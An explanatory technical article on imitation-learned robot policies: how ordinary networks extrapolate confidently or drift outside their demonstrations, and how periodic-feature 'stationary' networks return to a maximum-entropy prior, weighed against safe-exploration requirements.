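# Policy networks that return to maximum-entropy actions in unfamiliar states, and what they mean for safe exploration

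## What a policy should do where it has no data

A policy network is a neural network that controls an agent, such as a robot, by assigning probabilities to its possible actions in each situation. Engineers often train such a network on recordings of an expert doing the task. The recordings never cover every situation, so the robot eventually reaches one that none of them contains. A stationary policy network is designed for that case. It copies the expert near the recorded situations, and far from them it returns to one fixed distribution that spreads probability almost evenly over all actions. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) introduced the design for simulated robots in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, and Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) used it again in *XQCfD* to speed up learning on manipulation tasks. Both groups wanted robots to learn from fewer trials. Showing that near-random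 action is also safe in an unfamiliar situation would require separate evidence.

### Policies, demonstrations and drift

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup from a table. Its state is everything the controller reads at one moment, such as the joint angles and the cup's position. An action is a command to the motors. A policy is a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions for each state, which is also how *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) defines it.

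Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. For a finite list of actions with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A policy that always picks the same one of four actions has an entropy of 0 bits, and a policy that gives each a probability of 0.25 has 2 bits, the highest possible. Motor commands vary continuously within a bounded range, where the uniform distribution again has the highest entropy. "Maximum-entropy action" therefore means an action drawn uniformly from the whole permitted range.

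A demonstration is a recording of states and actions made while an expert operates the arm. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy these actions, searching for the network weights that maximise the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs. This objective has no term for states outside the recordings.

The omission matters because a cloned policy's own mistakes carry the arm away from the recorded states. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) calculate the loss for a policy that errs with probability ε at each step of an H-step task and earns no reward from its first error onward. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps of reward. Summed over all steps, the expected loss grows roughly as H²ε until it approaches its maximum, H. With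 ε at 0.001, the policy loses about 4.9 steps' worth of reward on a 100-step task and about 18.8 on a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. Researchers call this the compounding error problem.

Imitation error can be much worse for robots. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some control problems the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is also smooth and deterministic and disturbances to the system die out on their own. Ways around this result include expert data with enough spread and policies that commit to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies these two remedies, taking it as settled that changes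 to the learning procedure alone cannot remove the exponential growth.

So the arm approaches the cup a few millimetres too far to the left, responds slightly wrongly to the unfamiliar view, and moves further left, until it is over the edge of the table, where no demonstrator took it. That state is out of distribution (OOD), which means it is unlike the states in the training data.

Reinforcement learning lets the arm improve on its demonstrations by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Actor-critic methods use two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Training shifts the actor's probability towards actions with high estimates. If the actor starts as a clone of the expert, its first attempts over the table's edge are whatever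 the cloned network happens to output there. Palenicek and colleagues also penalise the actor for departing from the clone (KL regularisation), so a bad output can persist.

### Three meanings of "stationary"

Reinforcement learning uses the word "stationary" for three unrelated properties, and all of them turn up in this literature.

The term "stationary policy" usually means a policy that does not change with time, so it responds to a given state in the same way at step 5 and at step 50. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. A stationary distribution instead describes how often an agent visits each state in the long run under a fixed policy. Watson and colleagues use that term when they review older imitation methods, some of which try to match the imitator's distribution of visits to the expert's.

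A stationary process is a random function whose statistics stay the same when all its inputs shift by the same amount. Formally, for any states s₁, …, sₙ and any shift r, the outputs at s₁ + r, …, sₙ + r have the same joint distribution as the outputs at s₁, …, sₙ. The output therefore has the same distribution at every state. The relation between the outputs at two states depends only on the distance and direction between them, so nearby states can still have similar outputs.

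Only this last property gives the stationary policy network its name, and strictly speaking it belongs to the network's prior, which is its action distribution before training. Under the prior, the arm has the same action distribution over the table's edge as above the cup. Training on demonstrations changes the distribution near the cup, and the design is meant to keep the prior intact where there are no demonstrations.

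### The target rule

Watson and colleagues and Palenicek and colleagues state the behaviour they want in almost the same form. Write D for the demonstrations, p_D for an estimate of the expert's action distribution from them, and U for the uniform distribution:

π(a | s) = p_D(a | s) if s is in D, and π(a | s) = U(a) otherwise.

If there are few states, anyone can build this policy by counting. Suppose the arm has only four positions and four actions, and the demonstrators chose as follows.

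| Position of the arm | Left | Right | Lower | Close gripper | Resulting policy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cup | 0 | 0 | 18 | 2 | lower 0.9, close 0.1 | 0.47 bits |
| Left of the cup | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | right 0.75, lower 0.25 | 0.81 bits |
| Gripper around the cup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | close 1.0 | 0 bits |
| Over the table's edge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 each | 2 bits |

Each row is separate, so the 20 entries for closing the gripper around the cup don't affect the empty row. The designer can soften the jump between the two branches of the rule by adding one imaginary count to every cell. The probabilities then become more even as the data thin out. A position visited 20 times, with "close" chosen every time, gives that action a probability of 21/24, or about 0.88. A position visited once gives the recorded action 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, and an empty position still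 gives all four actions 0.25.

Such a table would be too large for a real arm. Dividing the range of each of seven joints into 100 steps gives 10¹⁴ rows, even without speeds or the position of the cup, and nearly all of them would stay empty. With a continuous state, two readings almost never match exactly, so "s is in D" would be false, and the arm would act at random, nearly all the time. The rule therefore needs to define when a state is close enough to the data.

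A neural network shares one set of weights across all states, which is how it can respond sensibly to a cup two millimetres from any recorded position. But as Watson and colleagues explain, this ties states together, whereas a lookup table allows a separate update for each one. Training that makes "lower" more probable above the cup also changes the network's output over the table's edge. At a recorded state, the training loss would expose an unwanted change and later updates would correct it. Over the edge there is no recorded action to compare with, so the change stays. In HetStat, the policy network they built to approximate the rule, Watson and colleagues try to keep the sharing between nearby states and remove it between distant ones.

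### Where the rule comes from

Watson and colleagues credit the rule to a policy they call MIMIC-EXP. Rajaraman and colleagues, who introduced the policy, named it MIMIC-EMP because it copies empirical action frequencies. It keeps a separate table for each time step, so it is non-stationary in the everyday sense that it changes with time. Watson and colleagues correctly describe it as having a stationary prior, but they use "stationary" in a different sense.

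Rajaraman and colleagues studied a learner that has N demonstrations of a task with |S| states and H steps, and no chance to practise. They proved that MIMIC-EMP's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most the order of |S|H² log(N)/N, however many actions there are, and that no learner can improve on this in the worst case by more than the logarithmic factor. This might seem to support acting uniformly in unfamiliar states.

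The proof does not support that reading. It compares MIMIC-EMP with an imaginary policy that uses the expert's choices in all states, including those absent from the data. On average over the possible data, the two do equally well in episodes that stay within recorded states. The proof counts the learner's reward as zero in any episode that leaves those states, then shows that such episodes are rare. This argument does not use the uniform distribution, so the same bound would hold for an arm that froze or always turned left in unrecorded states. In the simpler case of a deterministic expert, the corresponding theorem covers every policy that copies the expert in recorded states, whatever it does elsewhere.

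The reason is that, in the worst-case example behind the lower bound, the expert's action earns a reward in each state, and any other action sends the learner to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the episode. A learner without data on a state can only guess. Knowing the consequences of actions does help. Given the true dynamics of the task and a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues choose actions in unrecorded states by a calculation that tries to match the expert's pattern of state visits, and the error then grows no faster than H^1.5, rather than H². Uniform action is a default for a learner that knows nothing about consequences, but a robot arm's designers usually know something about what lies beyond the edge of a table.

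### Safe exploration and efficient exploration

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines exploration as taking actions that do not look best on current information but that help the agent learn about its environment. Efficient exploration aims to find a good policy in few trials, while safe exploration means learning by trial without causing unacceptable harm in the process. Wendl and colleagues distinguish the two by timing. The agent may perform poorly while it learns, but it must keep within the safety limit, in their case a cap on expected accumulated cost, in every episode.

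The definition of safety in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) fits the drifting arm well. A policy is safe at level δ if the agent can return to its starting state with probability at least δ whenever the operator recalls it. The definition applies to whole policies because the same action in the same state can be part of a safe policy and of an unsafe one. So whether one random movement over the table's edge is safe depends on the movements that follow.

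Moldovan and Abbeel also identified the assumption that puts efficient exploration in conflict with safety. Standard exploration methods favour states that the agent has rarely visited, and their guarantees assume that every state can be reached from every other, so that no mistake is final. But most physical systems would break before the agent had explored them. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a simple form of this conflict. An agent sees an input and either follows an existing policy, with a reward of at most 1 but no limit on the loss, or abstains for a reward of exactly 0. If the inputs vary widely enough, an agent that always tries the policy on its first turn can have an infinite expected loss relative to the best choices. Liaw and Plaut conclude that an agent in such settings should abstain where it has little evidence, whereas ordinary exploration methods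 would have it act to learn more.

Caution also limits learning. In this model, an agent that abstains learns nothing about what the policy would have earned, and when every input is far from familiar ones, Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per turn shrinks to zero. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety constraints often make learning slow and over-conservative in practice.

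When the arm is over the edge of the table, efficient learning and safety require opposite behavior. An efficient learner should try a wide range of movements, and a uniform distribution rules none of them out. A safe one should probably hold still, retreat the way it came, or ask for help. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) lists asking for help as an approach for states unlike any the agent knows. Under a uniform distribution over continuous motor commands, the command to hold exactly still has probability zero, and a violent command is as likely as a gentle one.

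*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that random actions may still do less harm than a bad plan pursued consistently. In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, random commands and no commands at all both caused larger errors than cloned policies at first, but these errors did not build up, and by the end both had outperformed every cloned policy. However, they had chosen a system that settles by itself after a disturbance, unlike a cup at the edge of a table.

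## What ordinary policy networks output far from their training data

The architecture and the weights that fitted the demonstrations determine what the arm's network outputs over the edge of the table, even though no demonstration constrains the output there. Researchers have found several patterns in theory and experiments, depending on how the new state differs from the recorded ones. In general, none of these patterns is the uniform distribution.

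### Why confidence grows with distance

Many networks consist of layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive output, the network's output is an affine function of the input, meaning a fixed matrix times the input plus a fixed vector. The points where units switch divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and the network computes one affine function in each region.

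Multiplying any input x by a growing factor c traces a ray outwards from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region cannot re-enter it. After a finite number of crossings, the ray stays in one region. There, output k equals c⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is row k of that region's matrix and a_k is a constant.

If the policy chooses from a finite list of actions, these outputs are logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities proportional to e raised to each logit. The ratio of two actions' probabilities is therefore e raised to the difference between their logits. Along the ray, this difference grows linearly with c, so the ratio grows exponentially, and the action whose logit has the largest slope ends up with nearly all the probability.

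*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, in almost every direction, scaling up a ReLU classifier's input drives the probability of one class toward one. The exceptions are directions in which two classes' logits tie for the largest slope. The theorem assumes that, in each region where the network is linear, the matrix mapping inputs to logits has no two identical rows. It covers convolutional, residual and pooling layers but requires piecewise linear units. Hidden units with bounded outputs, such as tanh, keep the logits bounded too.

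Suppose a policy has two actions, "right" and "lower". Let s be the gripper's distance in centimetres to the left of the cup, and let the demonstrations cover distances up to 10 cm. The network has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, s) and h₂ = max(0, s − 4). The logit for "right" is 0.5h₁ − 0.3h₂, and the logit for "lower" is always 1. Beyond 4 cm, the logit for "right" is higher by 0.2s + 0.2.

| Distance to the left of the cup | Logit gap in favour of "right" | Probability of "right" |
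|---|---|---|
| −20 cm (to the right of the cup) | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 cm | −1 | 0.27 |
| 4 cm | 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 cm (last demonstration) | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 20 cm | 4.2 | 0.985 |
| 50 cm | 10.2 | 0.99996 |

Here the policy happens to grow more confident in the sensible movement, but a slope of the opposite sign would make it equally confident in the wrong one. To the right of the cup, both hidden units output zero, so both logits have a slope of zero and the probabilities stay constant. The theorem's condition fails there because the two rows are identical. Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating the condition in this way unless its output is constant.

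Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common correction for overconfidence, but it only moves the effect farther out. With a divisor of 10, the example policy reaches a probability of 0.985 at 209 cm instead of 20 cm.

Hein and colleagues also measured how far out the effect begins by scaling up images of random noise until a classifier assigned 99.9% probability to one class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled images were invalid because their pixel values exceeded the permitted range, and the theorem does not directly apply to inputs restricted to a fixed range. On valid noise images, the digit network's average confidence was 0.46, compared with 0.99 on ordinary test images, and the CIFAR-10 network's was 0.83, compared with 0.95. A uniform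 output would have given 0.10.

A robot's joints also have limits, but the numbers that enter the network can still be very large, because engineers often divide each reading by its standard deviation in the training data. If the height of the table had a standard deviation of only 1 mm across the demonstrations, a table 5 cm higher shifts that input by 50 standard deviations.

### Full-strength commands from a Gaussian policy

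For continuous motor commands, an ordinary policy network usually outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian distribution for each motor. The controller draws a latent action z from this distribution and sends the motor a = tanh(z), which lies between −1 and 1. Training does not constrain μ or σ in states far from the demonstrations.

The argument about rays also applies to μ, which eventually rises or falls in a straight line unless its slope is exactly zero. A latent mean of 1 corresponds to 76% of the maximum command, and a latent mean of 3 to 99.5%. With μ at 3 and σ at 0.5, draws within two standard deviations of the mean give commands between 96% and 99.9% of the maximum, so the action distribution is very narrow even though the latent distribution is not.

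A badly extrapolated σ can do as much damage. Networks commonly output log σ, so when that output changes linearly, σ grows or shrinks exponentially. If σ shrinks towards zero, the policy becomes nearly deterministic. If it grows, tanh pushes most samples close to one of the two action limits. With μ = 0 and σ = 10, about 79% of commands are within 1% of full strength in either direction, compared with 1% under a uniform distribution.

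Watson and colleagues describe the behaviour of such policies outside the data as undefined, and write that they typically collapse to the action limits because of the network's extrapolation and the tanh function. They illustrate this with a plot but do not count how often it happens. The arm over the table's edge would then drive one or more joints at full strength in a direction that no demonstrator chose.

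### Shrinking variance in cloned policies

The ray argument allows σ to increase or decrease. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the measured variance decreased.

 

Rudner and colleagues cloned Gaussian policies from expert demonstrations of several simulated tasks. In one, a five-fingered robot hand unlatches and opens a door, and the data consist of 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. The state has 39 dimensions, so they plotted the policy's variance over the two directions in which the states vary most. The variance was fairly small along the expert's trajectories and nearly zero away from them. In an experiment with five random seeds, the variance at those distant states kept falling during training. Given a door position that was not in the data, the cloned policy produced what they call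 a "confident but incorrect trajectory".

Their explanation is that maximum-likelihood training uses the network's limited capacity to fit the demonstrations. The form of the loss may be another reason. For one recorded action a, the loss is log σ + (a − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant, which is lowest when σ equals the size of the error in μ. If the typical error falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the best σ also falls tenfold. Because the network shares its weights across states, σ can also fall in states far from the training data.

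Several standard remedies did not prevent the collapse:

- **An entropy bonus** rewards the policy for spreading its actions. Rudner and colleagues tried three strengths, which reduced the collapse but left the variance high near the demonstrations and low elsewhere, with scattered "islands" of high variance. The formula helps to explain this, because it averages the bonus over the recorded states only.
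- **Tikhonov regularisation** penalises large weights. It did not correct the pattern either, and at high strengths the network no longer fitted the variation in the demonstrations.
- **An ensemble** combines several separately trained networks, and its variance includes the disagreement between their means. The variance still collapsed in some regions away from the data, though not in all. Nothing in the training makes the members disagree at a state that none of them has data on.

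Setting a minimum for the policy's variance stops it from reaching zero, but does not make it rise in unfamiliar states. A cloned reference policy with very small variance can also destabilise later reinforcement learning.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on inputs increasingly different from the training data, such as blurred faces and sketches of objects the networks had been trained to recognize from photographs. As the inputs became more different, the predictions moved closer to a single constant, and networks with a Gaussian output predicted larger variances.

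The constant was close to the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction that minimizes average training loss when the network ignores its input. Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a signal that weakens as it passes through the network. Trained weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside those directions. Each layer therefore passes on a weaker signal, until the biases largely determine the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone gave a prediction close to the optimal constant.

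This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, as an example with a single unit shows. Suppose the unit has weights of 2 and 0 on its two inputs and a bias of 0.5. The training data lie near (1, 0), where the unit outputs 2.5. An input of (10, 0) lies further out in the same direction and gives 20.5. An input of (0, 1) is no larger than the training data but points in a new direction, and it gives only the bias, 0.5.

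A network is therefore more likely to become more confident when a state is extreme in a direction to which it already responds, which can easily happen when the input is a short list of joint angles and speeds. Its output is more likely to drift towards a constant with camera images, which have thousands of bounded pixel values and many directions absent from the training data. This drift is only a tendency. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues was more confident on noise (0.83) than on photographs from other datasets (0.74 to 0.80). Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network and photographs of faces with speckled noise. The noise strengthened the features of a network that estimates age, and its estimates rose. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

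For a cloned policy that chooses from a list, the optimal constant is the overall frequency of each action in the demonstrations. The earlier table of arm positions contains 48 recorded actions: 22 times "close gripper", 20 times "lower", 6 times "right" and never "left". The constant policy would have probabilities of 0.46, 0.42, 0.125 and 0, with an entropy of 1.42 bits, compared with 2 bits for the uniform policy. It would move the arm back to the right in only one step out of eight when the arm is over the table's edge, to the left of the cup.

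With a Gaussian output, the constant output has the mean and variance of all the recorded commands. If the expert drives a motor at 0.5 in half the states and at −0.5 in the other half, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The policy would then be less certain than in any recorded state, but its spread would still depend on the expert's commands, not the motor's full range. A network trained on squared error would output 0, a command the expert never gave, with no spread.

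The training objective therefore determines whether the constant output is cautious. Kang and colleagues used a task that paid +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. As the images became less like the training data, a network trained to predict the payoff of each option drifted towards predicting the average payoffs, −3.5 for each of the ten labels and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. Behavioural cloning has the same limitation. If the demonstrators never stopped to wait for help, the constant output assigns no probability to waiting.

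Kang and colleagues did not test imitation learning and left it for future work. Rudner and colleagues provide more direct evidence about cloned policies with low-dimensional states. They measured variance falling where it would rise under the drift hypothesis.

### Vision-language-action models under changed conditions

Newer robot policies, such as vision-language-action models, are much larger. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Two benchmarks from 2025 alter LIBERO's scenes and instructions.

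*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a task in which the robot should pick up a bottle of salad dressing. The model still made the grasping motion towards the bottle's usual place when the bottle was removed, and it followed nearly the same trajectory when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, the models still performed the original action on the original target in nearly all runs.

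These robots repeated one particular learned movement, rather than driving their joints to the limits or averaging over all demonstrations. A likely reason is that most of the scene was unchanged and the network did not respond to the change that mattered, so its features stayed close to those of a familiar task.

How a policy behaves and what probabilities it assigns to its actions are separate questions. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied four models that divide each command into discrete tokens and assign a probability to each token. They used the average probability of the chosen tokens as a measure of the model's confidence and compared it with the success rate over 500 runs for each combination of model and task set. Confidence was most informative around the middle of a task. Near the end it could be high even in failed runs,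 since a policy can assign high probability to its next movement after knocking over a bottle. This mismatch appeared on standard LIBERO tasks, so it does not require a change of conditions.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, found a similar mismatch in the model OpenVLA-OFT. Before the robot moved, the model's token probabilities differed from the actual success rate by an average of 21 percentage points, again on standard tasks. The success rate fell from about 78% on those tasks to 50% and 34% on two altered task sets, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. A separate estimator, which uses the model's internal features, had an average gap of 2 to 4 points on the altered tasks. But Huang and colleagues first recalibrated it on runs with known outcomes from each altered set, and a robot that has just entered an unfamiliar state has no such runs.

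Many recent models do not provide action probabilities. π0.5 uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a sequence of motor commands, so an observer can only draw several sequences and measure how much they differ. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) does this with five draws at a time on LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects. It reports the chance that a failed run shows more spread than a successful one, where 0.5 means the spread gives no information about failure.

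The result depended heavily on the task set. The figure was 0.94 on tasks about spatial relations, where the robot succeeded in 44% of runs; 0.85 on tasks with varied goals, where it succeeded in 33%; and 0.48 on tasks with varied objects, where it succeeded in only 21%. Lee and Har compared failures with successes under the same altered conditions, so the spread of the policy's actions may have risen in both. Even so, on the tasks with varied objects, the spread did not distinguish the many failures from the successes.

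## How periodic features make a network return to its prior

Watson and colleagues gave their policy network a last hidden layer of periodic units, such as sine waves. They chose it because the theory of random functions predicts its output far from the demonstrations. There, the latent action z, which is the action before tanh squashes it into the motor's range, should return to a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a fixed variance.

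### A linear model with random weights

Suppose the earlier layers turn a state s into K numbers, called features and written φ₁(s), …, φ_K(s). The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

z(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_Kφ_K(s).

Each weight in this network has a probability distribution instead of the single value it would have in an ordinary network. Before training, the weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance 1/K.

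A weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so z(s) is Gaussian in every state, and its values in any finite set of states are jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero everywhere in this case, so only the covariance between pairs of states remains to be specified:

k(s, s′) = (1/K) Σ φᵢ(s)φᵢ(s′).

This function, the kernel, is the inner product of the two states' feature vectors, scaled by the variance of the weights. It measures how strongly the latent actions in the two states vary together under the prior, so k(s, s) is the prior variance of the latent action in state s.

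The features determine the kernel. If the only features are the constant 1 and the state s, with weights of variance 1, the model is a random straight line with kernel 1 + ss′. The prior variance is 1 + s², which is 2 at s = 1 and 101 at s = 10, so the spread of the latent action depends on where the engineer put the zero of the scale. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) point out in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* that kernels built from the dot product of two inputs stay the same when the inputs rotate about the origin but change when they shift.

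A stationary kernel depends only on the difference r = s − s′, so it can be written k(r). The most widely used example is the squared-exponential kernel, k(r) = v·exp(−r²/2ℓ²). Here v is the prior variance and ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which latent actions stay similar.

### One demonstration

Let s be the gripper's distance from the only recorded position, measured in length-scales. The demonstrator chose a latent action of 1 there. The model has a prior variance of 1 and allows for noise with a variance of 0.01 in the recorded action. The standard formulas for a conditional Gaussian distribution then give

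mean = k(r) / (k(0) + 0.01), variance = k(0) − k(r)² / (k(0) + 0.01).

| Distance from the demonstration | k(r) | Mean of z | Variance of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The model copies the demonstrator almost exactly at the recorded position, but the demonstration has almost no effect three length-scales away. The variance returns to its prior value sooner than the mean does because it depends on the square of k(r). At two length-scales, the mean is still 13% of the demonstrated action, while the variance is already 98% of its prior value.

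With many demonstrations, the mean becomes a weighted sum of kernels, one centred on each recorded state, and it falls towards zero once the arm is far from all of these states. A network doesn't need to store the demonstrations to do this. Hertzmann, Fleet and Brubaker (2015), in *Bayesian Methods*, give the equivalent formula in terms of weights. If the weights have mean w̄ and covariance matrix C after training, the prediction has mean φ(s)ᵀw̄ and variance φ(s)ᵀCφ(s), plus the noise variance when predicting a new noisy observation.

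If the arm's recorded position is 15 cm from the table's edge, the mean at the edge is about 1% of the demonstrated action with a length-scale of 5 cm, and 60% with a length-scale of 15 cm. The return depends on distance from the data rather than distance from the edge, because the kernel contains no information about where the table ends.

### Why constant variance is not enough

Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021) write in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* that stationarity results in a return to the prior outside the data. That is true of the kernels they use, but stationarity alone does not guarantee it.

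Stationarity makes k(0), the variance before training, the same in every state. After training, the prediction in a distant state also depends on k(r), and it returns to the prior only if k(r) falls to zero as the distance r grows.

Two stationary kernels that never decay show the difference. Setting k(r) = 1 at all distances amounts to assuming that the right latent action is the same everywhere, so a single demonstration gives a mean of 0.99 and a variance of 0.01 in every state, including those over the table's edge. If k(r) = cos(r), the mean at a distance of π is −0.99, with the same variance. The model confidently predicts the opposite of the demonstrated action in a state where it has no data, and at 2π it predicts the demonstrated action just as confidently. A kernel that decays only partway, such as k(r) = 0.5 + 0.5·exp(−r²/2), returns the model only partway to its prior, with the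 distant mean settling at about 0.50 and the variance at 0.75.

Geometrically, a constant prior variance means that φ(s) has the same length in every state. A demonstration fixes the weights only along its own feature vector. If a distant state's feature vector is nearly perpendicular to that one, the demonstration gives almost no information about the latent action there, and the prior remains. If the vector points in the opposite direction, as it does for the cosine kernel at a distance of π, the demonstration still fixes the output.

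### Kernels as mixtures of waves

By Bochner's theorem, every continuous stationary kernel of a real-valued process is a mixture of cosine waves, cos(ωr), in which each frequency ω has a weight of zero or more. Every such mixture with a finite total weight is also a valid kernel. The weights cannot be negative because each one is the variance that waves of that frequency contribute to the function. At r = 0 every cosine equals 1, so the weights add up to the prior variance k(0).

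Weights spread over a continuous range of frequencies form a spectral density. By the Wiener–Khinchin relation, the kernel and the spectral density are Fourier transforms of each other, so each can be calculated from the other. A squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1 and prior variance 1 corresponds to frequencies with a standard Gaussian distribution.

The kernel decays with distance because the waves all peak together at r = 0, but those of different frequencies fall out of step and cancel as r increases. Four frequencies are enough to show this. Splitting the positive half of the Gaussian distribution into four equally probable parts and taking the median of each gives frequencies of about 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53. The average of their four cosines is 0.63 at r = 1, 0.08 at r = 2 and −0.01 at r = 3, compared with 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01 for the exact kernel.

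A kernel with a spectral density must decay to zero. The constant kernel has no such density because all its weight is on frequency zero. The cosine kernel also has none because all its weight is on a single frequency, so there are no other frequencies to cancel the wave. A finite network has finitely many frequencies, so it can only approximate the decay.

### From sine units to a stationary kernel

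To build these features, an engineer gives each hidden unit a random frequency ω, drawn from a chosen distribution p, and a random phase b, drawn uniformly between −π and π. The unit outputs √2·sin(ωs + b). For two states s and s′, the product of its outputs is

2 sin(ωs + b) sin(ωs′ + b) = cos(ω(s − s′)) − cos(ω(s + s′) + 2b).

The last term depends on the absolute position of the states, which a stationary kernel cannot. It averages to zero over all phases, because the phase moves it through two complete cycles, so only cos(ω(s − s′)) remains. Averaging this over the random frequencies gives ∫ p(ω) cos(ωr) dω, which is the mixture of waves in Bochner's theorem, with p as the spectral density (up to a constant that depends on the Fourier convention). The kernel of a layer with K such units is an average over K random draws, so it approaches this integral as K grows. If the state has several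 dimensions, ω is a vector and ω·s replaces ωs.

The phase must be uniform so that moving every state by the same amount d leaves the distribution of the features unchanged. The move adds ωd to the phase of each unit, and a uniformly random angle stays uniformly random after any fixed rotation. This reasoning applies to any periodic unit whose phase is uniform over a full period, but it doesn't explain decay, which depends on the distribution of frequencies.

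Rahimi and Recht introduced this construction, which they called random Fourier features, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) to speed up kernel methods, which compare every new input with much of the training set. On a census dataset with 18,000 examples, a linear model on 500 random features trained and ran in 36 seconds with an error of 5%, while a standard kernel method took 13 minutes with an error of 9%. On a dataset of forest types, the error was 11.6% even with 5,000 features, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. Rahimi and Recht attribute this poor result to the task needing something closer to memorisation than to smooth interpolation.

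Watson and colleagues found a similar problem when learning from demonstrations. When they drew the frequencies from a Gaussian distribution and kept them fixed, as the theory suggests, the network underfit the expert's actions. They therefore train the frequencies along with the other weights, and report that the frequencies' statistics changed little.

### How the frequencies set the smoothness

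A function made of low-frequency waves changes slowly, and adding high frequencies makes it rougher. The tail of the frequency distribution therefore determines how smooth the policy's latent action is. Meronen and colleagues show that if the frequencies follow a Student-t distribution with 2ν degrees of freedom, the layer has a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter ν. According to Rasmussen and Williams, a random function with this kernel has k derivatives, in the mean-square sense, only if ν is greater than k.

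As ν grows, the Student-t distribution approaches a Gaussian and the kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel, whose functions have derivatives of every order. At ν = 1/2, the Student-t distribution is a Cauchy distribution and the kernel is exp(−r/ℓ), whose functions are continuous but have no derivative. About 6% of frequencies drawn from a standard Cauchy distribution have magnitude above 10, whereas a standard Gaussian almost never produces one above 5.

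In the example with one demonstration, the exponential kernel gives a mean of 0.36 at a distance of 1, compared with 0.60 for the squared-exponential kernel. At a distance of 3, the exponential kernel gives the higher mean, 0.05 compared with 0.01. The exponential kernel is rougher, so it generalises less to nearby states, but it retains more of the demonstrated action in distant ones. Rasmussen and Williams cite the statistician Michael Stein's argument that the squared-exponential kernel is unrealistically smooth for many physical processes. They also doubt that noisy data can distinguish between values of ν above about 7/2.

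Meronen and colleagues derive the same result for three other periodic units. One is the sum of a sine and a cosine, which needs no random phase. The other two, a triangle wave and a repeating version of the ReLU, are made of straight segments. A triangle wave is a sum of sine waves at odd multiples of its basic frequency. Their contributions to the kernel shrink as 1, 1/81, 1/625 and so on, so the basic frequency supplies about 98.6% of the total. The higher frequencies slightly change the kernel's shape but leave it stationary.

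### Other activation functions

Meronen and colleagues compared several activation functions in the limit of infinitely many hidden units, where each type of unit has a known kernel.

| Hidden units | Prior variance far from the origin | Mean far from the data | Variance far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | grows with the square of the distance | continues a trend | grows |
| Sigmoid | levels off | levels off at a value that depends on the data | levels off |
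| Locally stationary | falls to zero | returns to zero | falls to zero |
| Periodic, with a decaying kernel | constant | returns to zero | returns to its prior value |

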